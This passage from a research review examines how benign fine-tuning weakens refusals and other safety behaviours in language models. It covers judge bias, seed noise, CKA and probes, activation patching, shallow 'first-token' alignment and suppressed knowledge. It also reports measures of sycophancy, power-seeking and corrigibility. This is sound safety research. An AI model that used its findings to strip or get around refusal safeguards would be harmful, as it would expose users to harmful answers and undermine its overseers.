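If s and f stay fixed, the measured change is the true change multiplied by s − f. This can reverse the measured order when a judge is better at detecting some harms than others. For example, a true rise of 10 points is measured as 5 if s − f is 0.5, while a true rise of 8 points is measured as 7.2 if s − f is 0.9. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models were generally poor judges of unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at detecting explicit harms such as violence. Refusals of requests for financial advice could therefore look more durable than they are.

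Fine-tuning can also change f by changing the style of the answers. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, looked for this in Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it with three random seeds on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese. They gave it 291 harmful prompts in those languages and Swahili, and an automatic judge, Qwen3Guard, marked the answers. In Korean, the harmful-answer rate rose from 5.2% to 17.9%.

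Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers from one of the seeds without knowing which model had written them. They found rises of 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 points, compared with the judge's 14.1. One of the authors, also reading blind, found no statistically clear rise. In one sample, among the answers this author considered safe, the judge had flagged 1 of 97 from the original model and 6 of 89 from the fine-tuned one. The counts are small, but such a change in f would by itself add more than five points to the measured rate. On a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1, the judge found a rise of 21.1 points in Korean, but only two of four readers found any.

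General damage to the model does not fully explain the Korean rise. The model's score on ordinary instructions did fall, from 6.32 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale. But random weight changes as large as those from fine-tuning moved the Korean rate by only 0.3 points in either direction.

Ranking the four languages by these results shows how much an order can depend on the measurement. The table gives changes in percentage points, and the last three rows are averages over the three seeds.

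| | English | Korean | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, seed 42 | 0.0 | +14.1 | +4.8 | +1.4 |
| Harmful answers, seed 1 | +0.7 | +10.3 | +3.8 | −1.0 |
| Harmful answers, seed 2 | +2.1 | +13.7 | +4.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmful answers, second set of prompts | +1.8 | +10.5 | +11.8 | +0.5 |
| Refusals of harmful prompts | −5.3 | −10.3 | −8.1 | −9.3 |
| Flagged answers to harmless prompts | +3.7 | +5.5 | +7.5 | +2.5 |

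Korean comes first and Chinese second with every seed, while the order of English and Swahili varies between seeds. On the second set of prompts, Chinese is slightly ahead of Korean, but the difference could be chance. Swahili has the smallest average rise in harmful answers but the second-largest fall in refusals. On the first set, Kendall's tau between the order by refusals and the order by harmful answers is only 0.33.

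Swahili's low position may itself be an error, because the judge agreed least with human labels there. The researchers translated the Swahili answers that it had passed into English and had it judge them again. The harmful-answer rate was then 17.9% before fine-tuning and 25.1% to 29.2% after. Chinese is doubtful for a different reason. Flags on harmless prompts rose by 7.5 points, more than the average rise of 4.4 on the first set of harmful ones, so the judge's reaction to the new style could account for all of it. (The harmless prompts were written to look dangerous, and a model that refuses less will answer more of them, so some of those flags may be correct.)

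### Random seeds and small samples

Fraser and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Dolly and on Alpaca, with five seeds for each combination. A seed fixes random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Including some further runs, they tested 150 models on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. After four passes over Dolly, the Llama model's harmful-answer rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Raising the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0 to 0.7 increased the average rate for Llama but had no clear effect on Mistral.

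Among the fine-tunes of Cao and colleagues, three seeds of the same recipe differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. The variation also depends on the behaviour. In *Safety for Whom?*, two seeds differed by at most 2.3 points on harmful answers but by up to 8 on refusals of harmless requests, so a single margin of error would not fit every behaviour. If a seed weakens every behaviour by a similar amount, the scores change but the order does not. Researchers therefore need to compare the rankings from different seeds as well as the scores.

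Small samples are a particular problem for rankings of harm categories. SORRY-Bench has only ten prompts in each of its 44 categories. With ten prompts, *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 24% to 76% for a refusal rate of 50%. Its two runs of an identical recipe had refusal rates of 20% and 40%, a difference of two answers. If all 44 categories had a true rate of 50%, chance would put at least one at 80% or higher more than nine times in ten, and at least one at 20% or lower just as often. Reliably telling a 50% rate from a 60% rate takes nearly 400 prompts per category.

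Unequal sample sizes can also distort an order. Elcock and colleagues used 250 prompts in each of their hallucination tests, 400 for refusal and 58,492 for BBQ. They ranked domains by the average size of the drift, regardless of direction, and noise inflates that average. On a 250-prompt test with a score near 50%, two independent measurements of an unchanged model would differ by 3.6 points on average, compared with 0.2 points on BBQ. Using the same prompts both times reduces this error. Sampling error also can't explain most of the drift under SFT, because RLVR models drifted far less on the same tests. But it could push factuality up the ranking and bias down.

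### The minimum a ranking should report

A published order of forgetting should come with at least the following:

- the score before and after for each behaviour, with the number of prompts and the score that guessing would get
- the order in both percentage points and log-odds, with any pair that changes places marked as unresolved
- separate rates for refusal, harmful compliance and incoherent text
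- accuracy on the new task, and the change on an ordinary test in the same format as each safety test
- the judge's agreement with blinded human readers for each behaviour, both before and after fine-tuning, and its flags on harmless prompts
- the order from each of at least three seeds
- for every pair of behaviours, how often the order survives when researchers resample the prompts and seeds

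## What do measures of internal representations show about forgetting?

Two safety behaviours can have the same test score even though one is much closer to failing. Researchers look for such differences inside the model. As a language model reads a prompt, each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations, and passes them on. The pattern of these activations is the model's representation of the prompt. If fine-tuning disturbed the representations behind refusal more than those behind admitting ignorance, refusal might be at greater risk of being forgotten.

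### CKA and linear probes

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a popular score for comparing two sets of representations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. To compare a model before and after fine-tuning, researchers give both versions the same prompts and record the activations at one layer. X is the resulting table for the original model, with a row for each prompt and a column for each activation, and Y is the table for the fine-tuned model. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

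CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score is 1 if the prompts keep the same arrangement relative to one another, and it falls towards 0 as that arrangement changes. Rotating all the activations or multiplying them by the same number makes no difference.

A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations. It computes a weighted sum of them and assigns every prompt whose sum is above some threshold to one class, such as "harmful". After fine-tuning, researchers can apply the original probe unchanged, as Cao and colleagues did, to test whether the layer still encodes the information in the same way. They can also train a new probe to test whether any weighted sum of the layer's activations can extract the information.

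Suppose a layer has one activation, which is 1 for two harmful prompts and −1 for two harmless ones. After fine-tuning, it is 0.5 for the harmful prompts and −0.5 for the harmless ones. YᵀX is then 2, XᵀX is 4 and YᵀY is 1, so CKA is 2²/(4 × 1) = 1, the same as if the activations had not changed. A probe with its threshold at 0 still classifies every prompt correctly. But the distance between the two groups has fallen from 2 to 1. If a later layer triggers a refusal only when the activation is above 0.8, the model will no longer refuse either harmful prompt.

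The table adds three other possible changes to the same four activations.

| After fine-tuning | CKA | New probe | Original probe | Distance between groups | Refuses harmful prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 (halved) | 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | No |
| −2, −2, −4, −4 (shifted) | 1 | 100% | 50% | 2 | No |
| −1, −1, 1, 1 (reversed) | 1 | 100% | 0% | 2 | No |
| 1, 1, −1, −9 (one outlier) | 0.53 | 100% | 100% | 6 | Yes |

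Only one change lowers CKA, and it is also the only one that leaves the refusals intact. Of the shift, the reversal and the halving, the distance detects only the halving, which is the one the original probe misses.

*POUR* (2025), a paper on removing learned data from a model, counts CKA's insensitivity to scale as an advantage, because training often rescales activations without changing what they encode. Many language models also rescale activations between layers, which would undo a uniform shrinkage but not one confined to the one direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts.

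CKA can also miss the complete loss of a small feature. Suppose the four original prompts have a second activation for their topic, with values 3, −3, 3 and −3, and the first activation is then set to 0 for all of them. No information about harmfulness remains, so a new probe does no better than chance. CKA is still 0.994, because topic accounts for most of the variation between prompts.

### Where image classifiers forget

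Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, used CKA to find out which layers are responsible for forgetting. They split CIFAR-10's ten classes of small photographs into two tasks of five classes each, and trained three types of image classifier on one task and then the other. During the second task, the layers near the input hardly changed, while those near the output changed a great deal. In a ResNet, CKA was 0.97 in the first block of layers and 0.22 in the last.

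The deep layers could change without causing forgetting, so Ramasesh and colleagues also intervened on the network. It learned the second task about as well with its earliest layers frozen, so those layers had not needed to change. After the second task, they reset some layers to their values from before that task. Resetting the deepest layers restored much more accuracy on the first task than resetting the earliest ones. These results are better evidence than CKA alone that changes in the deepest layers cause forgetting.

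*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) repeated the two-task experiment but trained new linear probes to measure forgetting. The table compares its ResNet results with the earlier CKA scores.

| Block | New probe's accuracy before task 2 | After task 2 | Change | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input end) | 63.54% | 64.62% | +1.08 | 0.97 |
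| 1 | 68.24% | 69.50% | +1.26 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 71.62% | 71.34% | −0.28 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 77.64% | 76.52% | −1.12 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 80.06% | 78.98% | −1.08 | 0.31 |
| 5 (output end) | 85.82% | 80.10% | −5.72 | 0.22 |

The network's own accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 63.64%, yet a new probe on the last block lost less than six points. Most of what the network needed for the first task was still there, but the output layer trained on the old activations could no longer use it. Both methods find the greatest damage in the last block. They disagree about its size, and CKA is a poor guide to the differences between blocks. Blocks 3 and 4 lost about the same amount, with CKA scores of 0.78 and 0.31. In a second type of network, VGG, a block with a CKA of 0.66 lost 6.06 points, slightly more than the ResNet block at 0.22. (The CKA scores come from Ramasesh and colleagues' networks, which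 were separately trained copies, so small mismatches mean little.)

CKA also does not distinguish improvement from deterioration. It fell slightly in blocks 0 and 1, where the probes found small improvements. This matters for safety research because fine-tuning can improve a behaviour as well as weaken it.

Training a new probe requires labelled examples of the old task, and the network can't do this for itself. Its users would therefore still experience the drop of more than 20 points, however much a probe could recover. Probe accuracy also doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Testing that requires interventions such as activation patching (copying activations from one model into another).

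### Why forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity

Ramasesh and colleagues also studied which second tasks cause the most forgetting, and their first two results seemed to conflict. In the first, a network that had learned to distinguish two kinds of object forgot less when it was then trained on two other kinds of object than when it was trained on two kinds of animal, which suggested that similar tasks cause less forgetting. In the second, a network first learned two kinds of animal and two kinds of object together, and training it on new objects then impaired its performance on the old objects more than on the animals.

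To explain this, they treated the network as a fixed set of features, g₁ to gₚ, and let only the final layer's weights change. One step of gradient descent on the new task then changes the network's score for an old example x by

Δf(x) = −η × Σ Θ(x, x′) × ∂L/∂f(x′)

The sum runs over the new examples x′, and η is the step size. The overlap Θ(x, x′) = Σ gᵢ(x) gᵢ(x′) measures how much the old and new examples share features. The last term is the slope of the new task's error, which is near zero when the network already gives the right answer.

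The two-weight model of refusal from the start of this report fits the formula exactly. A harmful request has the features (1, 1) and a harmless one has (1, 0), so their overlap is 1. Initially, the slope is 2u = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the formula gives a change of −0.1, which matches the first fall in the refusal score, from 1 to 0.9.

The damage is greatest when tasks share features but need different answers. Very different tasks have almost no overlap, so the old scores barely change. Almost identical tasks overlap heavily, but the network already answers the new examples correctly, so the slope is near zero. As a rough illustration, if the overlap is proportional to similarity s and the slope is proportional to 1 − s, the damage is proportional to s(1 − s), which peaks at s = 0.5.

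The conflict disappears because similarity depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. A network trained only on objects has not learned to represent animals differently, so its representations of animals overlap with those of its old task even though the animals need different labels. A network trained on both has learned to separate them, so training on new objects has little effect on the animal classes. To test this idea, Ramasesh and colleagues blended the images and labels of the old and new tasks in different proportions, and found that forgetting was worst for intermediate blends.

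The same reasoning could explain why Ung and colleagues' models lost so much accuracy on BBQ after training on ARC, whose questions use the same lettered format as BBQ's but always have a definite answer.

In this model of forgetting, the features never change, so CKA would stay at 1 and a new probe trained on those features would be as accurate as before, however badly the network did on its old task. Measures of representations can therefore fail to detect forgetting that comes from a change in how the final layer uses the features.

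### Published criticism of CKA

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving a subset of examples far enough in one direction can sharply lower CKA, even if the same classifier still separates the classes by the same margin. A single outlier is enough. In the four-prompt example, CKA approaches 1/3 as the outlier moves further away. With 300 prompts split evenly between 1 and −1, it would approach 1/299. The researchers also altered trained networks to make their CKA scores high or low with little effect on the networks' behaviour.

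More recent theory supports the criticism. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can approach zero for two networks that compute the same function. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), two representations can fail a CKA test even when all the distances between examples have the same order in both.

The usual formula for CKA also gives scores that are too high when a layer has many more activations than there are prompts, which is common with language models. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias. With 300 prompts and 2,048 equally variable dimensions, two unrelated sets of random activations would have a CKA of about 0.87. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the bias is usually smaller, but it can differ between sets of prompts.

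### Distances between concepts in language models

Elcock and colleagues measured the distance that CKA ignores. For seven of the behaviours in their study, they collected contrasting examples, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, or harmful and harmless prompts in the case of refusal. They recorded activations at the last token of the input and averaged them within each group, giving two points, μ₊ and μ₋. For each concept and model they chose the layer that best separated the groups, and calculated

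separation ratio = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ after fine-tuning / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ before

A ratio below 1 means that the groups have moved closer together. In the example with halved activations, it would be 0.5.

SFT reduced the ratio for several concepts. The changes were significant for refusal and power-seeking, while the ratios for stereotypes and coordination with other AI systems stayed comparatively stable. RLVR largely preserved the distances. Adding a KL penalty to SFT gave intermediate results. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on maths, the ratio for refusal was 0.87 with the weakest penalty and 0.92 with stronger ones.

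Elcock and colleagues then compared changes in distance with changes in behaviour across models and checkpoints.

| Concept | Correlation (r) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Refusal | +0.81 | +0.54 to +0.92 |
| Self-awareness | +0.81 | +0.60 to +0.93 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Stereotypes | +0.69 | +0.38 to +0.88 |
| Corrigibility | +0.65 | +0.29 to +0.85 |
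| Coordination | +0.57 | +0.19 to +0.82 |

All seven remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the widths of the intervals imply only about 20 checkpoints per concept, and checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The negative signs make the ratio hard to use as a warning. As the groups moved closer together, the refusal score tended to fall, but the scores for sycophancy and power-seeking tended to rise. Elcock and colleagues suggest that the extracted direction may represent the absence of a behaviour, or that the score may run the opposite way. Either explanation could be right, but a developer who saw a ratio of 0.9 for a new concept would need results from earlier runs to tell whether the behaviour had improved or deteriorated.

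The correlations also don't show that the ratio can rank behaviours, because each one compares different checkpoints on a single concept. Both correlations could still be strong even if refusal lost two points for every 1% of compression while sycophancy changed by half a point. To test the ranking, researchers would have to compare the ratios of all seven concepts within one fine-tuned model and check whether the most compressed concept belonged to the behaviour whose score fell most.

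### Drift on harmful prompts, layer by layer

A low CKA score after fine-tuning may only reflect the new task's style and format. To separate damage to safety from this general change, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, measured CKA separately on 300 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones. At each layer they calculated

drift ratio = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

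so a ratio above 1 means greater drift on harmful prompts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 10,000 worked solutions to maths, programming and general reasoning problems. The harmful-answer rate on HEx-PHI rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the smaller model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the larger. The table shows some of the layers, numbered from 0.

| Model and layer | CKA, harmful prompts | CKA, harmless prompts | Drift ratio |
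|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, layer 6 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 2.21 |
| 3B, layer 14 | 0.929 | 0.918 | 0.87 |
| 3B, layer 23 | 0.819 | 0.920 | 2.27 |
| 3B, layer 35 (last) | 0.459 | 0.472 | 1.02 |
| 7B, layer 17 | 0.780 | 0.853 | 1.50 |
| 7B, layer 24 | 0.737 | 0.623 | 0.70 |
| 7B, layer 27 (last) | 0.674 | 0.576 | 0.77 |

Total drift was greatest at or near the output, as in the image classifiers. But the drift specific to harmful prompts peaked in earlier layers, around 20 to 26 in the smaller model and 15 to 19 in the larger. In the last layers of the 7B model, harmless prompts drifted more than harmful ones.

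The ratio can be misleading. In the 3B model, layer 6 scores almost as high as layer 23, even though CKA at layer 6 barely changed on either set of prompts. Zhu and colleagues dismiss the early layers as noise. The two sets of prompts also differ in more than harmfulness. If harmful prompts have more similar representations to begin with, a shift of the same size will lower their CKA more.

Zhu and colleagues tested their choice of layers by penalising movement along a "safety direction", the average difference between activations for refusing and complying. When they applied the penalty to layers 15 to 19 of the 7B model during fine-tuning, its harmful-answer rate ended at 11.3%, below its starting rate. Extending the penalty to layer 23, into layers with drift ratios below 1, raised the rate to 19.3%. In the 3B model, penalising the peak layers reduced the rate only to 18.7%, and the rate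 returned to its original 10.0% only when the penalty covered layers 19 to 32. Choosing layers by drift ratio therefore worked at the first attempt in one of the two models.

They also compared movement along the safety direction with the change in harmfulness for individual prompts. The rank correlation was 0.475 in the smaller model and 0.277 in the larger, but only after they excluded the roughly 200 prompts in each model whose harmfulness score had not changed. The positive sign is puzzling because they define positive movement as movement towards refusal, so the correlation would link moving towards refusal with more harmful answers, unless they subtracted the later harmfulness score from the earlier one.

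Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model: the pretrained model, the aligned model, and the aligned model after fine-tuning on code with security flaws. At each layer, Giordani defined the alignment direction as the average difference between the aligned and pretrained models' activations, then measured how far along it the fine-tuned model's activations lay. They stayed close to the aligned model's in the early layers but moved back towards the pretrained model's in deeper layers.

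This fits the idea that fine-tuning erodes alignment training in the deeper layers, but the evidence comes from one model family, and the fine-tuning data was insecure code rather than benign data. Giordani also measured the direction on the same kind of code, where large changes are expected. One of the leading directions in which alignment had changed the model's representations of insecure code closely matched the leading direction for toxic conversations. If several safety behaviours depend on the same direction, they may weaken together, with no clear order among them.

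### Could any of these measures predict the order?

CKA, the separation ratio, the drift ratio and Giordani's projection can only be calculated on a model that fine-tuning has already changed, so none of them can predict forgetting before fine-tuning starts. They could give an early warning during training, but only if they changed before the behaviour did. Elcock and colleagues don't show this, because they correlate each checkpoint's distances with the same checkpoint's behaviour.

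To predict which behaviours will be forgotten first, a measure would have to estimate each behaviour's risk of loss using only the original model and the new data. The estimates would need to be comparable between behaviours, and their ranking would have to match the observed order of loss on models and tasks that were not used to design the measure. The measure should also do better than simple alternatives, such as ranking behaviours by their starting scores, and give low risks when nothing is lost.

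The formula for frozen features might help predict which safety behaviours will be forgotten first, because researchers can calculate the overlap between safety prompts and new data, and the slope of the new task's error, before fine-tuning begins. But Ramasesh and colleagues used it to explain a pattern in image classifiers, not to rank behaviours in advance.

Zhu and colleagues came closer by measuring the original language models. They found a "reasoning direction" by comparing activations for correct and incorrect solutions, then calculated its cosine with the safety direction, correcting for activations varying more in some directions than in others. A negative cosine means that activations that shift towards better reasoning also tend to shift away from refusal. The cosine was negative from layer 10 onwards in the 3B model and from layer 4 onwards in the 7B model, and both models later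 became less safe.

Two successes with the same behaviour in one model family are too few to show that the cosine predicts forgetting. Its strength also did not match the size of the loss very well. It reached −0.75 in the 7B model and only −0.23 in the 3B model, but harmful answers rose by similar amounts, 12.0 and 10.3 points. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned a 14B Qwen model, a Gemma model and a Ministral model on the reasoning data, and none of them gave more harmful answers afterwards. They report the cosine only for the 7B and 3B models, so we can't tell whether it would have wrongly predicted a loss in the other three.

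Forgetting also depends on the fine-tuning data. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the same 3B model on a different set of maths solutions, its harmful-answer rate rose only from 10.0% to 12.67%. The cosine in the original model was the same in both cases, so it could not have predicted the difference. The model's reasoning scores fell after training on the second dataset, so this training may not have moved it along the reasoning direction at all. A forecast would therefore need to estimate both which directions are dangerous and which way the new data will move the model, and none of these studies tested a measure that does both.

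## Is a lost safety behaviour erased or overridden?

When a model stops refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning, it may no longer represent them as harmful, or it may still do so without this affecting its answer. If models usually still recognise harmful requests after fine-tuning, then how well a model distinguishes them from harmless ones before fine-tuning is a poor predictor of how long its refusals will last. Predictions should instead be based on how the model's recognition of harm affects its answer.

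Suppose a model gives each harmful request a refusal score and a compliance score, then does whichever scores higher. If refusal scores 3 and compliance scores 1, the model refuses. Fine-tuning could erase the refusal behaviour by cutting its score to 0. It could also override the behaviour by leaving refusal at 3 and raising compliance to 4. The harmful-answer rate is the same in both cases.

### The case for an override

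Guo and colleagues make the most detailed argument that refusal is overridden. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples in 25 updates, and the harmful-answer rate on HEx-PHI rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. As a control, they trained a separate copy on science exam questions. Fine-tuning that copy on the same 100 examples lowered its accuracy on science questions from 90.9% to 77.4%. Safety fell far more than science accuracy, both in percentage points (69 against 13.5) and in log-odds (3.8 against 1.1).

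The fine-tuned Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Qwen2.5-7B is a clearer example because its harmful-answer rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, while its scores on MMLU and the science questions each fell by less than five points.

To look inside the model, Guo and colleagues used a version of Llama with 10,000 extra safety examples in its training. It gave no harmful answers before the benign fine-tune and 59.6% afterwards. They applied a technique known as the logit lens. Normally, only the last layer's activations pass through the output step that scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The logit lens applies that step to earlier layers too, showing which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. At each layer, the researchers calculated

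margin = highest score of any refusal token − highest score of any compliance token

for the first token of the answer. In the aligned model, the refusal score grew through the late layers and the margin ended up positive. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still grew, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the margin never became positive. This is the pattern an override would produce. However, the readings cover only harmful prompts, so they don't show whether the surviving refusal signal is a response to harm or appears for every prompt.

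Guo and colleagues then used activation patching to test for causes. They ran both models on the same harmful prompt, copied the aligned model's activations at one layer into the fine-tuned model, and measured

effect = (patched margin − fine-tuned margin) / (aligned margin − fine-tuned margin)

Patching from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one restored more of the margin at deeper layers, reaching 96.9% at the final layer. The reverse patch made the aligned model's margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that benign fine-tuning mainly disrupts the computation in late layers that turns recognition of harm into a refusal. Their curvature measurements also support this view.

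The 96.9% is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Only the output step follows the final layer, so copying the aligned model's final activations into the fine-tuned model almost guarantees the aligned model's first token. If fine-tuning had left the output step unchanged, the effect would have been exactly 100%, wherever the damage was. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, treat recovery from a last-layer patch as the ceiling and look for the earliest layer where a patch recovers half as much. In six aligned models, that layer was between about halfway and five-sixths of the way through the network. Although fine-tuning had also changed the layers above it, they could still produce refusals when they received the right activations. This suggests damage lower in the network than Guo and colleagues propose, but Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful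 examples, which may do a different kind of damage.

### Does recognition of harm survive?

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured recognition of harm and compliance separately in Llama-3-8B. They defined a harmfulness direction as the average difference between activations for harmless and harmful prompts, and a compliance direction as the average difference between activations for harmful answers and refusals. In the middle layers, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, so activations could move along one without moving along the other. After benign fine-tuning, activations for a new set of harmful prompts had moved considerably towards compliance but hardly at all along the harmfulness direction. Harmful and harmless prompts also remained in visibly separate clusters.

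This agrees with Cao and colleagues, whose probes could still detect harmfulness after refusals had weakened. But Zhang and colleagues judged the clusters by eye, from two-dimensional plots of one model. Movements along different directions are also hard to compare without knowing how large a movement along each would change the answer.

Lee and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that a probe can separate harmful from harmless prompts even in a model that has had no alignment training. Their original probes still separated the two after fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995. (AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing.) But a classifier that used only word counts scored about 0.84, and probes on three pretrained models without alignment training scored 0.907 to 0.944, against 0.946 to 0.976 for the aligned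 versions. Most of the separation therefore comes from pretraining and the wording of the prompts. If a probe still works after fine-tuning, that shows fine-tuning has not destroyed the model's representation of harm, but it doesn't show that anything from alignment training is left.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to recognise harmful prompts. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala et al., 2026) fine-tuned three guard models, which screen requests for other AI systems, on 2,000 Alpaca examples. In WildGuard, refusals fell from 35% to 5% while the separation between harmful and harmless prompts slightly increased, which is consistent with an override. In Granite Guardian, refusals fell from 85% to 0% and the measured separation fell to zero. However, all of Granite Guardian's answers became ambiguous, neither refusing nor complying, so the model may have stopped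 working altogether. The test also had only 20 harmful prompts, so WildGuard's refusals fell from seven to one.

### Safety in the first few tokens

The link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it may span only a few tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also compared aligned models with their pretrained versions, token by token, on harmful answers. The KL divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so alignment training had mostly changed how answers begin. They call this shallow safety alignment.

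A language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose these are 0.9 and 0.8, which gives 0.72. Alignment training can reduce this to 0.008 by cutting the probability of the opening to 0.01 and leaving the probability of the rest at 0.8. Later fine-tuning has to restore only the probability of the opening. Ordinary instruction data could do that by accident, since nearly all its answers begin by complying with the request.

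Qi and colleagues tested this explanation by protecting the opening during fine-tuning. In their method, each token's usual gradient is multiplied by

w = 2σ(β × (log p_aligned − log p_new))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the two probabilities are those the aligned and new models give the training token, and β sets the strength of the protection. At the start, the probabilities are equal and w is 1. Once the new model makes a token ten times as probable, w falls to 0.02 if β is 2, but only to 0.89 if β is 0.1. They used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

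The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over three runs, support the explanation. Its harmful-answer rate was 1.5% before fine-tuning.

| Benign dataset | Harmful answers, ordinary SFT | Harmful answers, protected opening | Task score, ordinary SFT | Task score, protected opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
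| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

Gemma-1.1-7B lost almost no safety on these datasets even with ordinary SFT, so it couldn't provide a second test.

When Guo and colleagues made fine-tuned Llama models begin every answer with "I'm sorry", the harmful-answer rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one with 256. They argue that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge of safety, so the models must have kept that knowledge. However, Qi and colleagues had found that refusal openings also make pretrained models with no alignment training look safe.

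| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B, pretrained only | Gemma-7B, pretrained only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what they were asked, and a model can learn this pattern from ordinary text. Starting the model's reply with that phrase would therefore restore refusals even if fine-tuning had erased everything the model learned from alignment training.

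### Forgetting as suppression

Research on ordinary knowledge gives stronger evidence that a model can retain what it appears to have forgotten. According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan showed in 2024 that changing the prompt can restore lost capabilities. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) use the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance that leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

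Zheng and colleagues trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained copies of the model on half of the original questions and tested them on the other half, whose answers were not in the retraining data. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% in copies taken early in the training on new people and to 96% in copies taken at the end, so the model had kept almost all the facts. Zheng and colleagues and Guo and colleagues agree that the lost behaviour is suppressed, but the first group traces the problem to layers near the input and the second to layers near the output, so it is still unsettled which part of the network is vulnerable.

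Palit and colleagues explain how suppression can affect many memories at once. If all the new answers come from one part of the vocabulary, the updates push the activations for old and new facts in the same direction. This hides the old answers but largely preserves the differences between them. A slower process then erodes individual facts. In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, removing the strongest single direction from each weight update brought back most of the hidden facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did not.

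If refusal works like this, training on benign examples with helpful answers could push activations for all requests towards compliance. Behaviours that depend on the same choice between refusing and complying would then weaken together. Individual behaviours might weaken in a distinct order only during the slower erosion.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found an order in the fast stage of forgetting. They trained small models on an artificial language with four levels of grammar rules, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of the rules. The models quickly stopped using the missing rules, always starting at the lowest level. The time this took at each level was proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept for each symbol and ℓ is the level, so with three rules kept, each level took about 1.7 times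 as long as the one below. The models could still interpret the missing rules in a text for orders of magnitude longer, and their representations of the different levels began to fade at about the same time.

Luo and colleagues attribute the order in which levels are suppressed to how strongly the new data changes the probabilities tied to each level. Halving the learning rate should double the time to suppression but quadruple the time until representations fade. They saw a similar delay between suppression and fading in a bilingual model fine-tuned on one language. Their explanation suggests comparing how strongly a new dataset would suppress each safety behaviour. But benign data contains no harmful requests, so its effect on refusal is indirect and harder to calculate than the effect of rules missing from the new data.

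### Does quick relearning prove that nothing was erased?

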